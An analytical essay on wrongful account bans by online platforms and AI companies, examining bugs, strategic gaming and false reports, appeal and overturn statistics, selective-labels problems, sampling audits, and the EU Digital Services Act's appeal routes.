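Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts between May and early July 2026. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) reports that one user said Discord had permanently suspended them over alleged child sexual abuse material after they posted a screenshot from the game Minecraft. Dellinger and others linked all the bans to pictures of grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. But Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, attributed only about 200 of the bans to grids and the other 8,000 or so to "other benign images", according to his statement in GMX's *Discord apologises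 for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026).

Discord also published an explanation of what had gone wrong. Its software checks uploads for pictures identical or similar to known harmful material, which can produce false matches. When it finds a match, it is supposed to block the user from uploading anything until a staff member has reviewed the picture. A bug turned this pause into a ban. Staff reviewed the accounts and cleared them, but the same bug prevented the software from lifting the bans.

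In the two fathers' case, Google's reviewers confirmed flags that were probably wrong. Discord's reviewers decided correctly, but their decision had no effect. A company can truthfully promise that a person reviews every flag and still leave thousands of innocent people banned if nobody checks that the software carries out the reviewers' decisions.

Discord noticed the problem only after it had banned 200 people in one weekend. That rate, about 100 bans a day, was not unusually high. The bug had already been causing about 130 a day if it began on 1 May, and more if it began later. The weekend stood out because the banned users had all posted grids, and one of them described the pattern publicly. Someone banned in May over an unremarkable photograph had no way of knowing that thousands of others had been banned too.

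Discord could have found the first cases of the bug within a day or so, without any help from its users, by searching daily for accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned. Overall statistics would not have shown the problem, because 8,400 accounts are only about one in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. The company admitted that it "should have caught this sooner" and promised better safeguards. It also said that it had unbanned everyone affected, but X users disputed this in a note attached to its post, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026).

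This doesn't explain why the software matched harmless pictures. Looser matching finds more altered copies of illegal pictures but also catches more harmless pictures. Discord's matching must have been far less exact than the published estimate for PhotoDNA, which is at most one false match in 50 billion. At that rate, Discord would have had to check about 420 trillion pictures to produce 8,400 false matches.

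Discord's engineers may have loosened the matching to catch more altered copies, but the company has not said so. If they did this in response to evasion, the false matches would be partly a result of adversarial Goodhart pressure. Alternatively, someone may have added a harmless picture to the list by mistake, which could explain why one weekend's false matches all looked like grids. On the available evidence, the false matches were ordinary errors that a bug turned into bans.

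### When offenders learn to look innocent

Computer scientists study this kind of adaptation under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a game in which an institution first chooses a classifier. Each person can then change their own signals, and does so if a favourable result is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the change. The institution wants to judge people as they were before they changed anything, so it has to anticipate their response when it chooses the classifier. Usually that means setting a stricter standard than it would if nobody changed their signals.

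When an institution raises its standard to counter gaming, innocent people have to meet the higher standard too. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) define the social burden as the average effort or expense that people who deserve a favourable result need to get one. They prove that, in their model, an institution can improve its accuracy against gaming only by increasing this burden.

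In a small example of this, a service gives each account a suspicion score and bans those at or above a threshold. It has 500 offenders, who all score 80, and 10,000 innocent users. Of the innocent users, 9,000 score 20. The other 1,000 score 60, perhaps because they travel a lot or use an AI agent. Anyone can lower their score by one point for $1 worth of money or effort, and everyone values keeping their account at $25.

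| Threshold | What offenders do | Offenders caught | Cost to each innocent user who scores 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, before anyone adapts | Nothing | 500 | $0 |
| 70 | Pay $11 to reach 69 | 0 | $0 |
| 58 | Pay $23 to reach 57 | 0 | $3 |
| 55 | Give up, since reaching 54 costs $26 | 500 | $6 |

The threshold of 70 works perfectly until the offenders learn about it, and then it catches none of them. Lowering it to 58 is worse, because the offenders still get through and innocent users now pay $3,000 in total. At 55 the offenders give up and the service catches them all, but innocent users pay $6,000. The 9,000 users who score 20 pay nothing at any of these thresholds. The whole cost falls on people who already looked slightly unusual, and Milli and colleagues show that it can fall hardest on already disadvantaged groups.

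The example assumes that everyone knows the threshold and how to lower their score, but services keep these things secret. A spammer who runs thousands of accounts can learn a lot from which ones survive, while an ordinary person has one account and no reason to study spam filters. If the 1,000 innocent users don't know that they need to change anything, the service bans them along with the 500 offenders, and its precision is 33%. Each innocent user then loses an account worth $25 instead of spending $6 to keep it. Secrecy also makes gaming more expensive for offenders, so publishing the rule is not obviously better.

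A service can avoid much of this trade-off if it finds a signal that offenders can't cheaply change. If each point cost offenders $3, they would have to pay $33 to get below the original threshold of 70. They would give up, and the service would not need to lower the threshold.

X's latest measure attempts this. By October 2026 it was asking some accounts with "unusual or automated-looking activity" to complete a "quick liveness check", a test meant to show that the user is a real person, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The check is a social burden in Milli and colleagues' sense, but for most innocent users it should be a small one, and much better than a suspension. A spammer with thousands of accounts has to pass it thousands of times. Some people may be unable to pass it at all, as happened with Instagram's faulty face check, described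 in the first section. And a liveness check would not have helped Instagram much in judging No Kings, because a real person can run either a helpful agent or a scraper.

### False reports and framed sellers

In Hardt and colleagues' model, people change only their own signals. In practice, they can also change someone else's.

User reports are a useful proxy for wrongdoing as long as most people report what they think breaks the rules. But if reports lead to bans, people who want someone banned have a reason to send false ones. In 2021 Joseph Cox reported in Motherboard, a technology news site, that people were charging to get other users' Instagram accounts banned. Some also offered to get accounts restored for a much higher fee. That December, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members had sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints about activists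 and government critics.

Instagram tells users that the number of reports does not determine whether it removes something. This policy makes sense, because requiring more reports would lead attackers to send more. But false reports can still do harm. Since January 2025, Meta has waited for a user report before acting on less serious violations, so a malicious report can trigger a check of a post that the company would otherwise have left alone. Each check carries some risk of a mistake, and someone who reports a hundred lawful posts by the same person needs only one or two mistakes to get that person a strike.

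*Prime and Punishment* (Dzieza, 2018), published in The Verge, describes what happened to Zac Plansky, who sold rifle scopes on Amazon. One morning he found that his product had received 16 five-star reviews overnight. They looked strange, so he reported them to Amazon. Two weeks later Amazon suspended him for manipulating reviews and froze his money. A rival had framed him, and it took him weeks to get his shop back.

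Amazon treated fake positive reviews as evidence that the seller had paid for them, which is reasonable if only the seller benefits. But once Amazon began suspending sellers over fake reviews, competitors had a reason to post them too. This is the clearest case of Goodhart's law among these incidents, specifically of its adversarial variant. False reports on Instagram are another example.

Sabotage also gets easier when a service acts on weaker suspicion. In the earlier example, suppose a rival can raise someone else's score for $1 a point. Getting an innocent user with a starting score of 20 banned costs $50 when the threshold is 70. After the service lowers the threshold to 55 to catch offenders who make themselves look innocent, it costs $35.

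Amazon can protect honest sellers by deleting fake reviews without automatically suspending the seller. Deletion removes the advantage no matter who bought the reviews, and a saboteur gains nothing. Amazon should suspend the seller only if it has some evidence connecting the seller to the purchase. That evidence is hard to get, so some cheats would get off lightly, and a seller who risks only the loss of the fake reviews has little reason not to try again.

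In 2019, after an investigation by Germany's competition authority, Amazon agreed to give sellers reasons when it suspends them and 30 days' notice of ordinary terminations. The reasons are more useful than the notice to a framed seller like Plansky, who needs to know what the accusation is. Amazon later introduced a scheme that gives sellers with good records a chance to resolve problems before it deactivates their accounts.

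### How quickly the companies corrected their mistakes

| Incident | Goodhart failure? | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| No Kings on Instagram | Probably not, though it resembles the extremal variant | 90 minutes for the page, four hours for full access |
| X's spam filter | No, a bug | About 12 hours for the filter, and within about two days for 99% of accounts |
| Discord's image bans | No evidence of one; ordinary false matches and a bug | Up to two months |
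| Plansky's Amazon shop | Yes, adversarial | Weeks |

No Kings was by far the most prominent of the victims, and it got its page back fastest. Stone said that an automated review had found the mistake about an hour after the suspension. If Meta runs that review on every account it takes down for suspicious traffic, an account with 50 followers would have got the same treatment. Stone did not say whether it does, so prominence may still have made the difference, as it seems to have done for the people whose bans Meta reversed after reporters called. *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* (DeFrank, 2026) reported that the coalition demanded that Meta make sure this never happens again "to any account".

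Prominence clearly did matter in Brazil, where President Lula's re-election campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts. Meta blamed technical errors. The electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally or face a daily fine of about $98,000. According to Wallace, Meta's response listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta can evidently provide fast human review when it has to, though this costs much less for two presidential campaigns than for billions of users.

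When one software error causes many wrongful suspensions, users can get their accounts back without help from a court or newspaper. X and Discord restored thousands of accounts at once because their engineers knew what the software should have done and could look up where it had done something else, without judging whether each user's explanation was believable. But the companies first had to notice the shared error, which took Discord about two months, even though its staff had been clearing the accounts all along.

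A framed seller can't rely on this kind of bulk correction. The fake reviews look the same in Amazon's records whether the seller or a rival paid for them, so someone has to investigate each case separately.

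## Anthropic's bans and what appeal statistics can show

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Anthropic (2026) also reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for that period. The figures start in the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) reports 1.1 million bans.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
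|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The last column includes only the errors that somebody appealed and a reviewer corrected, so it is not Anthropic's error rate.

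### From overturned bans to wrongful bans

If every successful appeal comes from a wrongly banned person, then

overturns per ban = e × a × s

where e is the share of bans that are wrong, a is the chance that a wrongly banned person appeals, and s is the chance that the review of such an appeal succeeds. The left side is 0.37% for the first half of 2026. Anthropic publishes none of the three terms on the right, and very different values fit.

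| Wrongly banned people who appeal (a) | Their appeals that succeed (s) | Bans that are wrong (e) | Wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.37% | 42,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 168,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 3.7% | 420,000 |
| 10% | 30% | 12% | 1.4 million |

The first row is a minimum, because neither chance can exceed 100%. The figures set no useful maximum. If only 3.5% of wrongly banned people appealed and reviewers recognised the mistake in about one in ten of those appeals, all 11.4 million bans could have been wrong. That is implausible, but ruling it out requires information beyond these totals.

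Even the minimum is approximate. Reviewers sometimes reinstate an offender who tells a convincing story, and if a quarter of the successful appeals were mistakes of this kind, the minimum would fall to 0.28%. Some appeals decided in January must concern bans from December. Anthropic also doesn't say how it counts a person who appeals twice, or one appeal that restores a whole company's accounts.

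The share of wrongful bans may also be much higher among ordinary users than among all banned accounts. Suppose 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes that spammers had created in bulk, and Anthropic was right to ban all of them. The 42,000 overturned bans would then be 3% of the other 1.4 million. With the values in the table's third row, 30% of those 1.4 million bans would be wrong.

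### Why the numbers jumped in 2026

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason. Several things could have contributed, with different effects on the ratios.

| Possible cause | Bans | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk fake accounts whose owners never appeal | Up | Down | Same |
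| More users, or new detectors as accurate as the old ones | Up | Same | Same |
| Looser thresholds | Up | Up, if innocent people appeal more than offenders do | Up |
| Better review of appeals | Same | Same | Up |
| What happened | Up 7.9 times | About the same | Up 3.2 times |

Bulk fake accounts can't be the whole explanation. If Anthropic had banned 10 million extra bots whose owners never appealed, and changed nothing else, it would still have received about 52,000 appeals, about one for every 200 bans. Better review can't be the whole explanation either, because it doesn't produce more bans.

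Combinations of causes fit well, though, and the totals can't show which combination is right. Suppose that one in five wrongly banned people appeals. Perhaps reviewers recognised half of those people as innocent in both periods, and the share of bans that were wrong tripled from 1.2% to 3.7%. Or perhaps 3.7% of bans were wrong in both periods, and reviewers went from recognising 16% of the innocent people who appealed to recognising 50%. The same published numbers could therefore mean that Anthropic became more careless or that it became fairer.

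Anthropic could find out which is closer to the truth by asking its current reviewers to re-review a random sample of the 2025 appeals. They would grant about 10% of them if review has improved that much, and about 3% if it hasn't.

Other details on Anthropic's pages rule out two simple explanations. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) named only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for action. By January, Anthropic (2026) had added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. This might have widened what counts as a ban, but it came one report before the jump. Anthropic also has a new classifier that detects CSAM that is not on any list. It accounted for 2,018 of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, but even the total is far too small to explain ten million extra bans.

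### What a low overturn rate means

凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news article, took the 10.5% success rate as proof that appeals to Anthropic are almost useless. It argued that most people who take the trouble to appeal must be heavy users and developers who depend on Claude. If they were all innocent, reviewers would be failing about nine in ten of them.

But offenders appeal too. An appeal takes a spammer only a few minutes, and someone who resells access to Claude may have more to gain from one than an ordinary user. If 10.6% of the people who appealed were innocent, and reviewers recognised them all, the success rate would also be 10.6%. Low and high success rates are therefore both ambiguous, as the low rate was for Google's appeals in the EU.

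This makes the overturn rate a bad target. Suppose a careful reviewer handles 1,000 appeals, 200 of them from innocent people, and restores 170 accounts, ten of which belong to offenders. If a manager sets a target of 10% because they think overturns reflect badly on the company, the reviewer has to refuse 70 more appeals. Even if those include all ten offenders, the other 60 are innocent people who lose their accounts for good. With a target of 25%, the reviewer would have to restore 250 accounts, at least 50 of which would belong to offenders.

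A company that wanted fewer overturns per ban could also ban a larger number of obvious bots, which would lower the ratio without preventing any wrongful bans. These would be Goodhart failures, though nothing suggests that Anthropic judges its staff this way. A safer approach would be to have a second person decide a sample of each reviewer's cases without seeing the first decision, and to judge reviewers by how often they were right.

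### What happens to people who appeal

Individual cases can't supply the missing terms in the formula, but they do show what makes people give up and what makes reviews fail.

On 17 April 2026, Patricio Molina complained in a post that Anthropic had cut off more than 60 accounts at his company, Belo. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's email cited a breach of the usage policy without specifying the rule, and that the only way to appeal was a Google Form. Employees lost their conversation histories and integrations. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, apparently accepting that the ban was a false positive, but by then Molina's post had caused an outcry. According to NDTV, he did not have the "faintest idea" which policy the company had breached.

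In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, describes something similar. About 70 colleagues reportedly woke up to emails suspending their accounts. Each email was addressed to one person and offered them a form, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for a cause. A day later, the company had received no answer to its appeal. Innocent people may be less likely to appeal if a notice leads them to think they did something wrong. Anthropic's help page now also describes a "Request a review" button for members of an organisation that it has put on hold.

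In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, the developer hugodaniel reports that he got no reply to his appeal or to a later message to support, only a credit note returning his money. He guesses that he was banned over the CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, but Anthropic never confirmed the reason.

Anthropic's listed grounds for bans are repeated violations of its Usage Policy, breaches of its terms, and creating an account from an unsupported location. The last became prominent in October 2026, when Russian users began to report bans. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) says these users included a manager at the Russian technology company Yandex and someone who had paid $200 a month for over a year. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so a ban on someone there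 is not a false positive, even if they used Claude harmlessly.

The cases outside Russia are harder to justify. Several people say they lost their accounts as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport to an identity check, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One lives in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic's policy on supported regions does not mention nationality, so a passport would be a proxy for where someone lives, and a bad one for emigrants. There may be another explanation. The man in New Zealand could have opened his account before he left Russia, and some people with Chinese passports passed the check although China is also unsupported. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and its *Identity verification on Claude* says only that the company uses the data to confirm who people are.

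These bans might be partly a Goodhart failure. Services usually infer location from an internet address, and people in unsupported countries hide theirs with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. If Anthropic began checking passports because VPNs had made addresses unreliable, honest Russians abroad are being banned because other people hid their locations. Showing this would require evidence of why Anthropic began the checks.

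A letter to a user in Georgia said a team had reviewed "a large number of signals" but did not identify them. If the ban immediately followed the passport upload, as users say, the team either completed its review very quickly or had reviewed the account before the passport arrived.

### Bugs and templates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says on its status page that an issue "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the status log, dates this to 5 June 2026. OpenAI identified the suspensions as mistakes within two hours and restored access in under six. Two hours after that it was still finding more affected users, and it closed the incident the next morning. It didn't say how many people were affected.

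Once a company announces a bug, people it banned for other reasons will hope that the bug explains their case too. According to rvarella in *Account Deactivated*, one user received a ban email on 5 June and had the appeal rejected automatically. An OpenAI support agent suggested appealing again, but the user said the system did not allow it. The agent then said that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and would not change its decision or explain it. The user asked how to disprove an accusation without understanding it. The user may have broken a rule, or the bug may have caused the ban and a reviewer missed the error.

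In *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, Haruhi968 (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected a second appeal within seconds, after an AI agent had closed the support case as a duplicate. In the *Account Deactivated* thread, a user says OpenAI first called the ban an error and promised to restore access, then wrote that it was upholding a "warning", while the account stayed closed. A cybersecurity recruiter lost an account for "Cyber Abuse" and blames CVs pasted into ChatGPT while recruiting people to test computer systems by legally attacking them. *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* gives only the recruiter's side, but the explanation is plausible because a CV that lists hacking skills shares a lot of vocabulary with a request for help with hacking.

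Users of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, tell similar stories. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, subscribers discuss losing access after connecting a third-party tool called OpenClaw. One waited three weeks before being told that Google could not restore the account. In *Paying customer blocked by automated False Positive (Antigravity/Gemini CLI)*, a web developer describes being suspended just after a request to analyse a shop's privacy policy. The developer says Google left the appeal form unanswered for two weeks. Google's consumer support staff said they had no access to the system that could lift the suspension.

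These posts can't show how often appeals succeed, but they suggest that a and s can both be well below 100%. An innocent person who reads that others waited months for an answer may never appeal, and vague notices weaken the appeals that people do send.

### Selective labels

A bank that refuses someone a loan never learns whether that person would have repaid it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives this as an example of selective labels, a problem in which one of the possible decisions prevents the outcome from being observed. A court that keeps a defendant in jail can't observe whether the defendant would have come back for trial, and an employer never sees the work of a candidate it turned down.

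Account bans have the same problem. If a service leaves a spammer's account open, it will probably notice, because the spammer will go on sending spam. If it bans an innocent person, the account produces no further evidence that could reveal the mistake, so the service learns about false positives mainly through appeals.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) say in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't solve this, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of showing its outcome. A ban threshold violates that assumption because the service bans every account above it, leaving no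 similar accounts open for comparison.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling some of the gaps with experts' judgements where the experts consistently agree. This would help with obvious bots, but it would also carry over any mistake the experts share. Google's reviewers may have shared such a mistake about the fathers' medical photographs.

Using appeals as training data has a different flaw, because the corrections come only from people who appeal. Suppose a service wrongly bans 1,000 paying users and 1,000 free users. Half of the paying users appeal, but only 5% of the free users do, and half of the appeals in each group succeed. The service then has 250 corrected examples from paying users and 25 from free users. If it treats every other ban as correct, its training data will mislabel 975 of the 1,000 bans of free users. The next version of the classifier will make fewer mistakes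 about paying users but keep wrongly banning free users, and the appeal statistics will look better.

Penalties for misusing appeals could skew the data further. *Transparency & content moderation* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company may act against people who misuse its complaints process. That should deter some spammers from flooding the process, but it might also keep nervous innocent users from appealing.

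### Auditing the bans that nobody appealed

A service can estimate how many unappealed bans were wrong by having people review a random sample of them. The reviewers should not know which accounts the service banned, so it needs to mix in some accounts it did not ban.

Anthropic had about 11 million unappealed bans in the first half of 2026, if each appeal concerned a different ban. If an audit of 1,000 of them found 30 mistakes, the estimate would be 330,000 wrongful bans, give or take about 120,000. In that case, since Anthropic overturned another 42,000 bans, only about one wrongly banned person in nine would have won an appeal. If the audit found no mistakes, the true share of mistakes among unappealed bans would very probably be below 0.3%, and Anthropic would have good evidence that its critics were wrong.

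At 15 minutes each, 1,000 reviews would take 250 hours, which is very little compared with the work of handling 398,000 appeals. But if nine in ten bans hit bulk fake accounts, only about 100 of the 1,000 reviews would cover other accounts, so Anthropic should sample separately by the reason for the ban and by whether the user was paying. It should also sample rejected appeals to learn how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

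An audit has the same weakness as Meta's sampled precision figures, since labellers can repeat the original mistake. Staff also have to read the private conversations of people who never asked for a review, which is a real intrusion when users confide in a chatbot. Removing names would reduce the intrusion.

Audits work best for bans over something a user has already done, because the evidence is still in the logs. They are less useful when the service bans an account for what it expects the owner to do. To check those predictions, the service would have to leave open a few randomly chosen accounts that it would otherwise ban, and watch them. Wei notes the connection with multi-armed bandits, problems in which a decision-maker sees only the result of the option it picks and so must sometimes try the others. A service could do this with little harm for suspected spam by limiting how much each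 account can send, but it would be indefensible for suspected child abuse.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC and 620 government requests for data other than content in the first half of 2026, but no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI does publish figures for the EU, but they can't be compared with Anthropic's because OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

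OpenAI has come closer to describing an audit. In its report for 2024, it says that human raters periodically check its automated systems for accuracy, that internal experts review the work of its human agents, and that a person reviews each appeal. It gives no error rate for bans. The one number it offers is a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test, which measures how well the model sorts text and images, not how many accounts were wrongly closed.

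Google reports complaints about some of its services under the same EU law. According to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, in the second half of 2025 YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of 7 million complaints, and Google Shopping did so in 90.3% of 2.3 million. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. Maynard's table lists neither Google's AI model Gemini nor Antigravity.

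The reversal rate is a weak measure of errors, although Maynard calls it the closest thing in the EU data to a "self-graded error rate". Shopping's rate might be higher than YouTube's because Shopping makes far more mistakes, or because its sellers complain only when they have a good case. These complaints also mostly concern individual posts and listings, so the rate would be a poor guide to wrongful bans even if it did measure errors.

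The hostile Chinese headline about Anthropic was possible only because the company had published its totals. Companies that publish nothing avoid such headlines, which gives them a reason to stay quiet unless the law requires more. The law may soon require more of OpenAI. The EU has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

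## The EU's right to appeal outside the platform

People in the EU who lose a social media account can challenge the decision before an independent body, usually free of charge, even after the platform has refused their appeal. This right comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Camille Hanson, whose business is in Portugal, could probably have used this right after Meta refused her appeal, because at least one independent body had been accepting disputes about alleged fraud since December 2025.

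### From the notice to the courts

Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give banned users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons that includes the facts they relied on, the rule they applied, the part automation played, and the ways to appeal. Platforms don't have to give this statement to people who spread deceptive commercial content in bulk. That exception makes sense for spammers, but it also denies an explanation to anyone a platform mistakes for one.

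Many notices fall short of the standard. In May 2026 Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found that Meta had closed his Facebook account and two linked Instagram accounts, one of them for a podcast. Ströbele Romero reports that Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he followed the link to appeal, the page listed his documents as already under review, although he hadn't sent any. Meta said it gives reasons as the DSA requires.

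Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) summarises earlier studies of this database. They found that platforms mostly cite a breach of their terms without naming the provision. The database also lacked an explicit way to record some actions on accounts, which makes bans harder to study than deleted posts.

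The next step is a complaint to the platform itself, which Article 20 gives users at least six months to file, free of charge, against a ban or a removed post. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not reach it solely by automated means. The original ban can still be fully automatic, though the EU's separate rules for platform workers are stricter on that point. Article 20 doesn't specify how much a person has to do, so software could prepare nearly everything and leave a reviewer to approve it. But refusals that arrive within seconds, such as those X users described in March 2026, would be hard to reconcile with Article 20 if any of those users were in the EU.

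Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent settlement body that a national regulator has certified. Users choose the body, and they don't have to complain to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees. The body cannot force the platform to follow its ruling. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine certified bodies in eight EU countries.

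A user can also go to court at any stage, and the court's ruling is binding. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in July 2021, before the DSA existed, that Facebook's terms had to give users advance notice of an intended account suspension, a reason and a chance to respond. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached Article 17 when it made a Dutch researcher's account harder to find and gave him only a vague explanation. Both users won largely because of how the platform had treated them, which is easier to prove than a classifier's error. Few people will sue over a personal account, though, and one of the fathers banned by Google decided against it.

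Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms, meaning services that spread users' material to the public, and they exempt small companies. They generally don't cover private email or photo storage, and they probably don't cover a chatbot that talks to each user privately. A father in the EU who lost his whole Google account could use Article 21 for his YouTube channel but probably not for his email.

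### Warnings for repeat offenders

Article 23 comes closest to a rule on when a platform should ban someone. It requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. The platform must consider how many illegal items the person posted, what share of their posts these were, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended.

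A simple strike count leaves out the second of those factors. A five-strike limit treats an account with five violations among six posts the same as one with five among 2,000. The first looks like an account created for abuse, while the second looks more like a busy shop whose pictures the software keeps misreading.

The warning requirement applies only to manifestly illegal content, not to everything a platform forbids, so it protects fewer people than it seems to. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For those decisions, the DSA has a more general requirement that platforms act proportionately and respect users' fundamental rights. Its preamble also allows stricter measures against serious crimes such as CSAM,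 so a ban after a single confirmed image does not in itself conflict with Article 23.

### How many people use it

Users contested 165 million decisions through internal complaints in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The European Commission rightly presents this as a success for users' rights, but it also means that platforms made that many decisions they later reversed. The total combines posts, listings and accounts, so it doesn't show how often complaints about bans succeed. A reversal rate is also a poor measure of errors, as Anthropic's figures showed.

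Platforms let the other 115 million or so decisions stand, and users take very few of these any further. In the first half of 2025, dispute settlement bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Numbers have grown quickly since then. Appeals Centre Europe, which has its reviewers in Dublin and covers the main Meta services, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for that year divides its 10,285 decisions into three groups:

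- It reviewed the material and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases (17%).
- It reviewed the material and upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases (12%).
- It never received the material and made a default decision in the user's favour in 7,378 cases (72%).

The Appeals Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. If default decisions count as wins, users won 88% of the time, but in most of those cases nobody outside the platform had looked at what the user did.

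Nearly three-quarters of the cases the Appeals Centre reviewed came from people who had reported a post and wanted the platform to remove it, so even the 59% is mostly about something other than wrongful penalties.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Reviewed | Overturned, as a share of those reviewed | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on their account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
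| Removal of their post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Someone else's post staying up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |

The number of default decisions about bans is estimated by subtracting the other two rows from the total. The Appeals Centre calls these disputes "account suspensions", but they include permanent bans. They became its most common type of dispute soon after it began to accept them in June 2025. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests from banned users. About one in 270 of these requests had led to a ruling in the user's favour by someone who had seen the evidence.

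The share of reviewed decisions that the Appeals Centre overturned rose to 74% in the year to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The Centre had started taking disputes about fraud, and it found a violation in 86% of the more than 1,000 cases where a platform had left up a suspected scam, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*. Adding these cases raised the overall rate, so the increase doesn't show that platforms had become worse at judging accounts.

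### Why the evidence doesn't arrive

When someone disputes a ban, the Appeals Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If nothing arrives within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user by default. If a disputed post is still online, the Centre's reviewers can open the link themselves. Only the platform can supply a post from a closed account, so the Centre depends most on the platform's cooperation when users have lost their whole account.

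Meta sent the material in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram bans, or about 2%. According to Appeals Centre Europe, some platforms said they could not find the content, even though the user had supplied all the agreed details. Others sent something else, such as the user's profile biography. Some argued that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeatedly sharing violating content. The Appeals Centre rejects this argument, and seems right to, because Article 21 covers the same decisions as Article 20, including account closures.

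Platforms may sometimes be right that they can't find the content. The most common reason for the disputed bans was a breach of the platform's account policies, and a platform that thinks an account is fake may have acted on login patterns or shared internet addresses, in which case there is no offending post to send. Eder and colleagues add that some platforms struggle to trace their own moderation decisions from start to finish, which makes an account's history hard to assemble. But a platform that can't reconstruct why it banned someone can't have properly reviewed that person's internal complaint.

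Asking for only the last post also makes it harder for an outside reviewer to find mistakes in bans based on strikes. Suppose a platform bans accounts after five strikes, and each strike has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. At least one strike is wrong in 41% of bans, and without it the user would still have an account. But the fifth strike is wrong in only 10% of bans, so a reviewer who sees only the post behind that strike will miss about three-quarters of the bans that depended on a wrong strike. The user could have disputed the earlier strikes at the time, but few people will go to an outside body over a warning.

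### Where the 35% applies

The Appeals Centre cautions that its figure for bans comes from fewer cases than its other figures. The small number isn't the main problem, because if the 150 cases were a random sample of the 5,000 eligible disputes, they would put the true share within about eight percentage points of 35%.

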